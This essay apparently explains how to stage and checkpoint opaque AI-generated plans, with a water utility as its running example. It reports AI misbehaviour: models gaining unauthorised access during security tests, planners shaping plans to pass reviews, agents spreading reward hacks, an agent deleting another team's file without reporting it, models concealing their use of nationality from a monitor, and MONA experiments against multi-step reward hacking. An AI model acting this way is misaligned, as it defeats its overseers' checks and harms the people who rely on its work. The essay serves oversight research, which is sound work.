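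This measure is harsher than it looks, because some of the flaws did little damage. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still got the payment right in 66% to 78% of cases, which means many people who trusted the plan were right in practice. The currency plan is a fairer test because it could not succeed unless somebody changed it. Of the people who could not edit it, 80% to 89% trusted it.

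The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and an agent built today would probably get most of these jobs right. The study is more informative about the reviewers. Being involved made them less confident and took more mental effort, and those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the results were correct. If errors become rarer but no easier to see, reviewers will have less practice at finding them.

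### Explanations and revisions

A much smaller study tested whether it helps to let people see an explanation of a plan or request a revision, both of which operators might ask of a planner at a checkpoint. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Plans from a conventional planning program were always correct, and those from a language model were correct half the time. In one version the participants also received an explanation, and in another they could ask the model to revise its plan from a chosen line onwards.

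| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust at the end, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

With an explanation, participants judged 1.76 of the 2 plans correctly, a statistically significant improvement on the plain language model, but their trust hardly changed. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one truthfully stated whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, where. Participants read this before giving their verdict. The result therefore shows that people make better decisions when someone reliable tells them the answer, and even then they got about one plan in eight wrong. When a planner explains its own opaque plan, nothing guarantees that the explanation is accurate.

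The revisions are more troubling. People who had asked for a revision trusted the planner a little more and judged its plans a little less accurately, although neither difference was statistically significant in so small a group. Chen and colleagues suggest that they may have expected the revision to correct any mistakes and so read it less critically, even though the same model had written it and was just as likely to make errors. The utility's managers could likewise raise a concern at any checkpoint, get back a revised plan that mentions it, and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

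### What users of coding agents do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, in ordinary work. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. A month later, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

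These figures show how often people intervene, but not whether they intervene at the right moments. Suppose 2 in every 100 requests are harmful. A user who reads each request carefully might refuse those two and another five out of caution, while a user who clicks almost at random might also refuse seven but would usually miss both harmful ones. Both users approve 93%. To tell them apart, a company would need to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those its users refused.

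In all of these studies, the users could have checked the work with enough effort. A traveller can compare an itinerary with her own list of places, and a programmer can run the code. The people with the flawed currency plan had the full request in front of them, and it asked for two transactions. The utility's managers have nothing similar to check their plan against. If the plan leaves out a step that the towns would need in a drought, the managers can read every line and not know that anything is missing. These studies may well understate how often operators would approve a bad stage.

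## Could the planner shape its plan around the checkpoints?

So far the flaws in the water utility's plan have been honest mistakes that would have been there even if nobody had intended to review it. But a planner could take into account that the managers will look at the meters after the first stage and the energy bill after the third. Or the plan may come from a process that discarded many plans that did badly at such reviews. Either way, the plan could be better at passing its checkpoints than at serving the towns. A good result at a checkpoint would then be weaker evidence that the plan is sound than the earlier calculations assumed.

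This could happen in three ways:

- The planner wants its plan completed.
- Its developers trained it with a reward for plans that people approve or complete.
- It has no goals, but people keep the plans that reach the end and discard the rest.

### A planner that wants its plan completed

A planner with this goal has reason to treat each checkpoint as an obstacle. It might schedule an easy success just before each review, move irreversible stages earlier, or leave out a measurement that would reveal trouble. The old dispute over plan-writing AI was partly about whether such systems would have goals of this kind, but the goal need not be ambitious. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational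 security and to the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

A model with that second fault might do whatever gets a plan through its reviews, even if its only goal is to finish the job. The incidents are only indirect evidence for this, because none involved a staged plan and Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

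### A planner trained on reward

In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If plans that open with a quick saving get better scores, the model will learn to open with one, even if it has no information about reviewers.

Some models also act on what they believe about the scoring. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, an automatic grader rewarded a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. They then measured how much more often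 the first copy used the style. For example, if the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In two tests, a late version's honesty also depended much more than an early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

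The trend comes from one training run of an old model, and from coding tasks and honesty tests rather than long plans. But the utility's managers still have reason to be cautious. If they announce that they will judge the third stage by the energy bill, a planner with this tendency may write a third stage that lowers the bill but achieves little else.

### Plans that survive their reviews

Selection can have similar effects on a planner that has no goals and receives no further training. A developer might give the planner a library of completed plans as examples, or sell several planners and withdraw the ones whose plans customers abandon.

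The imperfect alarm from the earlier calculations flags half of flawed plans and a tenth of sound ones. Suppose that the rate for flawed plans is an average over two kinds of flaw. The alarm catches 90% of plans with a visible flaw, such as a pump schedule that causes low pressure at once, but only 10% of plans with a hidden flaw, such as a shortage in a future drought. Suppose also that customers stop every plan that raises an alarm, and that the planner writes new plans with the same mix of strengths and flaws as the plans that were completed.

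| | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Share of flawed plans the alarm catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plans | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| After one round | 88% | 1% | 11% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 89% | 0.1% | 11% | 11% |

After one round, the plans have improved enough that committing to the whole plan at the start is worth about 51 units on average, up from 20. But the checkpoint is no longer effective, because an alarm now raises the probability of a flaw only to 0.2. With an exit cost of 10, stopping is the better choice only once that probability reaches 0.275. Managers who rely on the alarm's old record will stop too many sound plans.

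Selection can also make the plans worse. A plan that runs down the drought reserve may look better at early reviews than a sound plan, which often costs money at first. If plans with hidden flaws never trigger an alarm and sound plans still trigger one a tenth of the time, the share of plans with hidden flaws grows each round, to about 26% after ten rounds and half after twenty.

The order of the stages matters too. Suppose half the plans put the ten-year contract and other commitments before the first review, which raises their exit cost from 10 to 150. Every new plan has a 0.2 probability of a flaw, whichever order it copies. With the original alarm, managers who always make the better choice stop 18% of the plans with the lower exit cost and none of the others. After ten rounds, about 88% of plans have the higher exit cost. The completion rate has risen from 91% to 98%, so a developer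 who measured success by completion would think the planner was improving, but the average value of a plan has fallen from about 30 units to 22.

These results depend on invented numbers and the assumption that new plans copy old ones faithfully. They show that selection could favour flattering or sticky plans without anyone intending it. How strongly it does so in practice is unknown.

The closest evidence is about agents that copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen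 an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop it spreading, because most agents copied it anyway. A developer who kept failed plans in the library as warnings might therefore spread their faults. However, these tasks were short and checked automatically, and an agent copying a trick to pass a test is quite different from a planner learning how to arrange five stages.

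### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

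| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

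The best rates are low, but a stage of a plan may involve many tasks. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks is about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. These figures are only illustrative, because real work may give an agent opportunities to cheat more or less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

Other tests have given worse results. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in tests of models' cybersecurity skills. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, and that when the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.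 Operators should not expect to discover cheating by asking the agent.

These figures describe what agents do while carrying out tasks, not how often a planner arranges a plan to pass its reviews. That would be harder to count, since someone would have to know what the plan would have looked like without the reviews.

### Entrepreneurs who need the next round

Investors who fund projects in stages have the same problem with entrepreneurs. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) analyses a venture capitalist who funds a project in rounds and can abandon it. The entrepreneur then has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are, so that the investor is less likely to stop. Economists call this *window dressing*. In an earlier version of the model, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), the entrepreneur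 always engages in window dressing when the project is financed with an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

Their remedy is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. If the results look very good, the investor is more likely to exchange it and take a large part of the company. An entrepreneur who exaggerates therefore risks losing much of the company, and with the right terms has no reason to exaggerate.

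Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, argues that this remedy can fail because the prospect of losing shares after good results also weakens the founder's reason to work hard. His alternative is to pay founders well when investors remove them. In his model, a founder turns out to be capable with probability *a*, and capable founders always get a good report. Before knowing which kind they are, founders choose how much to manipulate, which gives a weak founder a probability *m* of getting a good report too. The founder's best choice is

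m = (1 − a)(B + Y − E) / k,

or zero if this is negative. Here B is what staying in charge is worth to the founder personally, Y is the pay of a founder who stays and fails, E is the payment on leaving, and k is how costly manipulation is. With a = 0.5, B + Y = 10 and k = 10, half of weak founders get a good report if they would leave with nothing. With a payment of 6 the share falls to a fifth, and with a payment of 10 it falls to zero.

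Founders with little money often can't offer such a contract, because the payment would leave too little to repay the investors. Laux concludes that some manipulation will then remain, and that when funding comes in stages, it is worst in the ventures where staging would be most valuable. His model also predicts more manipulation in fields such as biotechnology, where outsiders find the results hard to interpret, much as they would with an opaque plan.

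Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds that staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than paying everything at the start, and that manipulation in early rounds tends to persist. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015), a working paper, adds that efforts to prevent manipulation work better when they target the first round. This gives the utility another reason to examine the first stage closely, which is also when stopping is cheapest.

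All of this theory is about people who know what they are doing, but a planner trained on reward could arrive at the same behaviour without any such knowledge. The loan that converts into shares has no obvious counterpart for an AI system, which owns nothing to lose. The payment on leaving has a counterpart, because a developer can avoid lowering the planner's score when operators stop a plan for a good reason. But if every stopped plan scores as well as a completed one, training does little to favour plans worth completing.

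### Training a planner one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a different way to train such systems. They address *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They call it *multi-step* if the system earns a high total reward and follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but insufficient separately. A planner that chose a lenient measure of efficiency in the first stage and scored well on it in the third would fit this definition.

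A plan shaped around the checkpoints can be hard to detect because an early step may undermine the evaluation of a later one. The system may also do things that no expert understands. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, they can't always tell whether a baffling plan with a high score is brilliant or has exploited the measure.

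Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to make the total of present and future rewards as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ the reward at the next step, and so on, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. It replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement, A₁, of how useful the action will be later:

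r₁ + A₁

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

Suppose the planner is choosing between a one-year and a ten-year contract for the utility, and training gives it 10 points when operators complete a plan. They complete 82% of plans with the short contract and all of them with the long one, because the long one makes stopping too expensive. The long contract also loses the planner 1 point immediately. Ordinary training favours the long contract, which averages 10 − 1 = 9 points to the short one's 8.2. Under MONA, an overseer who thinks the two contracts equally useful gives each of them, say, 5 points. The long one still loses 1 point, so the short one wins by 5 to 4. If the overseer wrongly thinks the long contract will help the towns, MONA will favour it too. But MONA won't favour the long contract for making the plan too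 expensive to stop, unless the overseer counts that as useful.

Farquhar and colleagues state the idea as a theorem about incentives. A system has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. On a diagram of causes and effects, arrows must lead from the system's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its choice of action. In ordinary training, an action affects every later state and all later rewards count, so the incentive covers all those states and rewards. MONA doesn't count later rewards, so the incentive covers only the present state, the immediate reward and the present approval.

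The last of these is a weakness, because the system still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its action is a good one. The theorem also covers only incentives, so a system might still find a multi-step strategy by accident, or pursue one because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere in training. MONA can't guarantee good behaviour from a planner that already aims to get its plan completed, though it may make such a planner less likely to cheat.

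### Three experiments

The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. In each task, they gave the same rewards under both and changed only whether rewards from later steps influenced earlier steps.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | The tests were too easy, and the code often failed independent tests | Lower measured scores, but better results on independent tests |
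| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then accept or reject it | Nationality still influenced decisions, although a monitor almost never found it mentioned | Nationality did not influence decisions |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | The agent interfered with the camera and collected the reward twice | The agent pushed in one block, as intended |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that is weak by current standards, and had only two steps each. The third was a simple grid with more steps. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. To test whether the system was using nationality, they changed only the applicant's nationality. This greatly lowered the ordinary system's score but made little difference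 to the score of the system trained with MONA.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the system for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The results hardly changed. They suspect the model's earlier training had already taught it not to mention nationality openly, so it found a less visible way to use the information. A planner could likewise hide something from its reviewers even if nobody had ever penalised it for showing it.

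Farquhar and colleagues also started the camera task with an agent that already cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. The method can correct some undesired behaviour that a system had before the training, at least in a simple grid.

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, later checked the published camera task result in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath used the original team's released data and confirmed that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. With MONA, the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the full experiment.

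Heath also replaced the ideal overseer, which computed the correct approval for every action, with one that had to learn from examples. The best version led to no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had probably learned too little to do much, including cheat. These runs are therefore weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

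### When approval depends on results

A further experiment by Farquhar and colleagues matters most for staged plans. In their earlier version of the loan task, approval came from an AI rater that judged the rewritten application. In the new version, a second model, which was no longer learning, used the rewritten application to make the loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined the approval. The system in training still looked only one step ahead, but nationality again influenced the decisions. The system had learned to write applications that steered the second model towards the rewarded answer.

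The same thing could happen to a planner if its developer collected checkpoint results from many customers and used them to score first stages. Having people carry out the later stages wouldn't prevent this, because in the experiment too, something other than the system in training made the final decision. Training could favour first stages that steer the operators towards results that score well, even if neither the operators nor the developer understood why.

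The researchers list six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how well things would go if the overseer completed the task.
2. The overseer predicts how well things would go if the AI system continued, without seeing what it does.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer completes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
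5. The AI system completes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The AI system completes the task in reality, and the overseer scores the result. This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Their main experiments used the second source. The third is riskier than it looks, because traders in a prediction market could correctly anticipate a high score without caring whether the plan deserved it.

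In staged execution, operators rely on results to decide whether to continue because they can't judge the plan in advance, but using those results to train the planner is risky. If the utility closes its old works for two weeks in July and the pressure holds, the managers have learned something about this plan, and their decision to continue doesn't change how the planner writes plans. If the developer then trains the planner on thousands of such trials, the planner will get better at producing plans whose trials go well. Some of those plans will be better for the towns, but others will merely avoid the problems that the trial measures.

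The two uses are hard to keep apart. A developer may count completed plans as successes, or choose its next model by how many customers stayed with the last one. The managers' decision to continue then becomes part of the selection described earlier, whether or not they know it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Flaws that checkpoints miss could spread the same way.

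### What the method gives up

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, the system could still have cheated within its second step alone. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the system can't do unacceptable damage within it. Some stages, such as closing a treatment works, are harder to divide this way.

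The method also gives up good strategies that people can't foresee. AlphaGo would probably not have learned Move 37 this way, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. But a system trained with MONA can still do better than the experts who guide it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer can say exactly how well an expert would do after each possible action, a system that always picks the action with the best expected result will do at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess player who chose each move by how well a master would do after it would play at least as well as the master. If the overseer's approval instead reflected the best possible play from then on, the system would find the best possible strategy.

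Neither of those overseers exists for the utility's plan. The plan is opaque because the utility's engineers can't say how useful the contract will be once the works has closed. A planner trained on their approval would tend to propose stages whose benefits they could foresee. Its plans would be easier to check, but it would be less likely to find the savings the engineers had missed, which were their reason for asking an AI system. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to accept this tradeoff yet, because better monitoring was enough for the systems of the time. They thought the method might become worthwhile sooner where people could not tolerate even a few hidden failures and did not trust their monitoring to find them all. A town's water supply in a drought could well be such a case.

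## How should the stages and checkpoints be designed?

A planner that might gain from easy reviews should not be the one to decide where the reviews go. The operators can redraw the stages themselves, because even if they can't judge the whole plan, they can usually say which steps would be hard to reverse and which would test something they doubt. They have at least seven ways to improve on the planner's version:

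| Choice | Failure it addresses | A practice that uses it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put checkpoints just before commitments, not at equal intervals | The review comes after stopping has become too expensive | NASA reviews a mission before it starts building | Work waits for a decision |
| Move revealing steps earlier | Evidence comes too late to use | Drug companies test a drug on a few hundred patients before several thousand | The early test costs money and may be less realistic |
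| Keep and fund the fallback | The alternative decays | London's flood planners secure land for barriers they may never build | The operators pay for something they may not need |
| Cap the total exit cost | Many affordable commitments add up | Banks limit what they lend to one borrower | The operators lose discounts for long contracts |
| Fix stop conditions in advance | Reviewers explain away bad results | Clinical trials set boundaries before they begin | A rule may halt a sound plan |
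| Let someone other than the planner choose and collect the evidence | The planner aims at whatever the operators will measure | Independent boards monitor clinical trials | Outsiders know the system less well |
| Give the decision to people who did not approve earlier stages | Reviewers defend their own past choices | Banks hand bad loans to a separate team | New people need time to learn |

A cap has to cover the whole plan, because ten steps can each have an acceptable reversal budget and still add up to an unacceptable total. Before the water utility's managers sign anything, they should add the cost of getting out of it to the exit cost they already have. With the imperfect alarm from the earlier examples, a cap above 122 would be useless, and the managers would want to set it well below that in case their estimates are too low.

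Some evidence for the last choice in the table comes from a 1997 study by Barry Staw and two colleagues, which covered 132 Californian banks over nine years. Banks admitted to more bad loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers had left. Some boards may have replaced their managers to clean up the loans, so the change of managers may not fully explain the increase.

### When each option expires

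Water planners in the Netherlands and Britain time their decisions by working backwards from the date when the present arrangements will fail. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. Planners first define success in measurable terms, such as a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They then estimate each possible action's *sell-by date*, when it would stop meeting that target, under several different futures. Finally, they draw the actions as lines on a metro-style map, where terminals mark the sell-by dates and transfer stations show where they can still switch to another action.

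In a simple example from the paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each work for the rest of the century. Action B would work for only about five more years, after which people would also have to pay for A, C or D. A review in year eight would find A, B and D all working, but the map shows years earlier that B will not last.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. These are four of the ten actions they compared:

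| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make water levels more flexible | 2030–2040 | Lowest |
| Raise the spring level by 0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | Lowest |
| Raise it by 0.6 m and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | Higher |
| Raise it by 1.1 m and adapt the structures | After 2100 | Highest |

They concluded that the country could begin with cheap measures and still carry out the big, expensive rise around 2080, as long as planning rules kept people from building where the higher water would go in the meantime. The dates came from expert judgement and earlier modelling, and they were sensitive to the target. Newer model results suggested that the existing arrangements would last about 50 years instead of 30 if the country was really willing to accept a shortage once in ten years.

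The plan also needs *signposts*, which are quantities to monitor, and *triggers*, which are the values at which people must act. A trigger resembles a stop condition, but it usually starts the next action instead of halting the current one.

Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, describe how this worked in practice. Several of them had helped run the Dutch and British programmes, so they are not neutral judges. They found that the maps helped officials agree on long-term plans and kept options open that short-term pressures might have closed. Finding the tipping points was much harder. Even if the climate changes rapidly, it can take three or four decades of measurements to distinguish a change in peak river flows from natural variation. Dutch officials suspended one attempt to date the tipping points for fresh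 water because their policy goals were too vague. An official evaluation in 2016 concluded that it was too early to tell whether the approach would help once construction was under way.

The utility's managers can draw such a map of their own alternatives, because they know how long the old treatment works would remain usable after closing, when its licence expires, and how long it would take to build a replacement. They can't do this for the planner's route because they don't know when or why it might fail.

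### London's next flood barrier

After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences that go with it. The Environment Agency, which operates the barrier, now has to decide what comes next. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to find the latest safe date for such a decision:

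decision date = date the threshold is reached − lead time − margin for uncertainty

The threshold is the value of a measurable quantity, such as sea level, at which the present defences stop being good enough. The lead time is how long it takes to plan and build the next ones. The margin allows for the sea rising faster than expected.

According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will stop giving the required protection against storm tides in about 2070. The agency must choose by 2040 between seven options, which range from upgrading the existing barrier to building a new one downstream with locks for ships. The agency may move its deadlines if sea level projections change, but the heights it requires for the flood walls will stay the same.

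The Environment Agency has already moved some of the dates. In its first full review of the plan, summarised in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it brought the choice of barrier forward from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the agency close the barrier less often. Ramsbottom and Reeder had assumed that the barrier could close 70 times a year and stay reliable, but Brand and Haigh, whose team built a tool for projecting closures, give a limit of 50 a year on average, so that engineers have time to maintain it.

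The same review shows why the agency was right to keep its options open. In 2012 it favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 it had found that the costs and benefits of all the options differed much less than it had thought. If it had given up the land for the other options in 2012, it would have lost a site at Gravesend that now looks about as good as the two favourites.

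To keep that choice, the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one, and many others want to build on the estuary. Bloemen and colleagues point out that reserving land restricts what people can do with it and takes political willpower.

The utility could use the same calculation. Suppose its engineers expect that in 15 years the towns will need more water than the network can supply without the old works, and that a replacement would take eight years to build. With a margin of three years, the managers must decide by year four whether to build a replacement. That date doesn't depend on the planner's schedule, so they should hold a review then whether or not a stage has just ended.

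### Five looks at a clinical trial

Doctors who run a clinical trial want to stop early if the treatment clearly works or clearly does harm, but each time they check the results, they risk mistaking chance for a real effect. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference between two groups of patients at least as large as the one observed. By convention, doctors call the difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. If they test at this level five times during the trial and stop at the first significant result, a treatment with no effect will seem to have one about 14% of the time. The figure would be 23% for five separate trials, but it is lower here because each check includes the patients from earlier checks.

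Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks at the data raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also calculated that testing at 1.07% each time would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three well-known ways of setting the boundaries. The table gives the p-value below which a trial would stop at each of five equally spaced looks. The O'Brien-Fleming column comes from the formula below the table.

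| Look | No correction | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | About 5% | 5% |

Statisticians measure the difference between the groups in standard errors, a unit that allows for the amount of data. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the difference at look *k* has to exceed

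2.04 × √(5/k)

standard errors, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. In effect, one group has to build up the same total lead over the other whenever the doctors look. A lead of that size is almost impossible by luck after a fifth of the patients, and merely unlikely after all of them. The protection is cheap. In simulations that *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports, adding one interim look under this rule raised the maximum size of each group from 500 to at most 519.

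A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke used related boundaries. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients but stopped at the first interim analysis, when 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up, because the benefit had crossed the boundary. They had enrolled 221 patients by then, and the final estimate from all 221 was almost the same as the early one.

These boundaries guard against declaring success too soon, but using them to look for harm would miss a great deal of it. Suppose a treatment causes enough harm that the full trial would detect it 90% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. At the first of five looks at the data, that harm would cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary in only about 1 in 1,000 trials, compared with about 30% of trials using the uncorrected 5% threshold.

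Trials therefore monitor safety separately. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, that was to enrol 1,650 people. The researchers had planned no formal early test of whether the drug worked, but they ended the trial after 557 people had enrolled because some participants had serious rises in liver enzymes. They followed the participants for another six months and also found that the drug had worsened cognition.

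An opaque plan calls for the same asymmetry. Good early results tempt operators to sign the long contract now or skip the next review, so they should demand very strong evidence before doing either. They can act on much weaker evidence of harm, especially while the exit cost is low. At the utility's first checkpoint, for example, the managers should stop if the probability that the plan is flawed exceeds the 0.275 threshold, even if the plan is still more likely to be sound.

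Trials also restrict who sees interim results. An independent board reviews them, and Ciolino and colleagues advise the board to share them with no one but one statistician and to tell the researchers only what it recommends. The utility could file its stop conditions with the regulator before the first stage and withhold some from the planner, so the planner couldn't design its stages around those. But the planner also couldn't warn the managers if one of the withheld conditions made no sense.

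Ciolino and colleagues prefer stopping rules that don't bind the board, because other information may justify continuing. Adner and Levinthal, however, argue for strict criteria. A workable compromise is to let a stop condition halt the work automatically and let an outside board restart it only after publishing its reasons.

### Gates that hold back money

NASA divides a mission into phases and holds a *key decision point* before each one. The most important one comes after the preliminary design and before NASA commits to building the spacecraft. By then, NASA expects the engineers to have shown that prototypes of any new technology work in realistic conditions. A large project also needs a budget and schedule that it has an estimated 70% chance of meeting. A review board from outside the project examines all this, and a senior official decides whether to release the money.

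The gate sometimes stops a project. In 2012 NASA refused to go ahead with GEMS, a small X-ray telescope, because its expected cost had risen too far above the limit. The much larger James Webb Space Telescope passed the same gate in 2008 at an estimated cost of about $5 billion. US law also requires NASA to stop spending on a project after 18 months if its development costs grow by more than 30%, unless Congress votes to continue. Webb's costs grew by more than that, and Congress let it continue. The telescope finally cost nearly $10 billion and has worked extremely well, so a gate hasn't necessarily failed when an expensive project passes it.

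Two examples are too few to show how often gates work, and companies' experience with them is discouraging. Robert Cooper, who popularised the "stage-gate" process for developing new products, has complained that many companies' gates hardly ever stop a project once it is under way. Reviews of the F-35 programme never stopped it either.

Drug development is the main exception. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and many of the rest end after a mid-sized trial that tests whether they work. This is partly because most candidate drugs don't work. But the process also has features that the utility could copy: the trial addresses the main doubt directly, it comes before the most expensive stage, and a regulator with no stake in the drug will see the results.

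### The water utility's plan, redesigned

In the planner's version, the only alarm comes after the old works has closed, too late for the managers to act on it, so the plan is worth no more than if it had no checkpoints. Here is how they might redraw it:

| Stage | Planner's version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fit meters | Fit meters, and in the same months draw down one small reservoir, time its recovery, and shut the old works for two weeks in July |
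| 2 | Sign a ten-year contract | Sign for one year, with a right to renew |
| 3 | Move pump scheduling | Move one district at a time and save the old settings |
| 4 | Close the old works | Stop using the works but keep its licence and a small crew, and run it every month |
| 5 | Change how the utility uses its reservoirs | Lower them in steps to a minimum that the managers fixed before stage 1 |

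The changes to the first and fourth stages do most of the work. The next table values each of them separately, with the same imperfect alarm in every row:

| Version | Exit cost when the alarm can come | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's version | 150 | 20 |
| Old works kept usable, so that closing it adds nothing to the exit cost | 90 | 25.8 |
| Revealing test moved to stage 1 | 10 | 40.2 |

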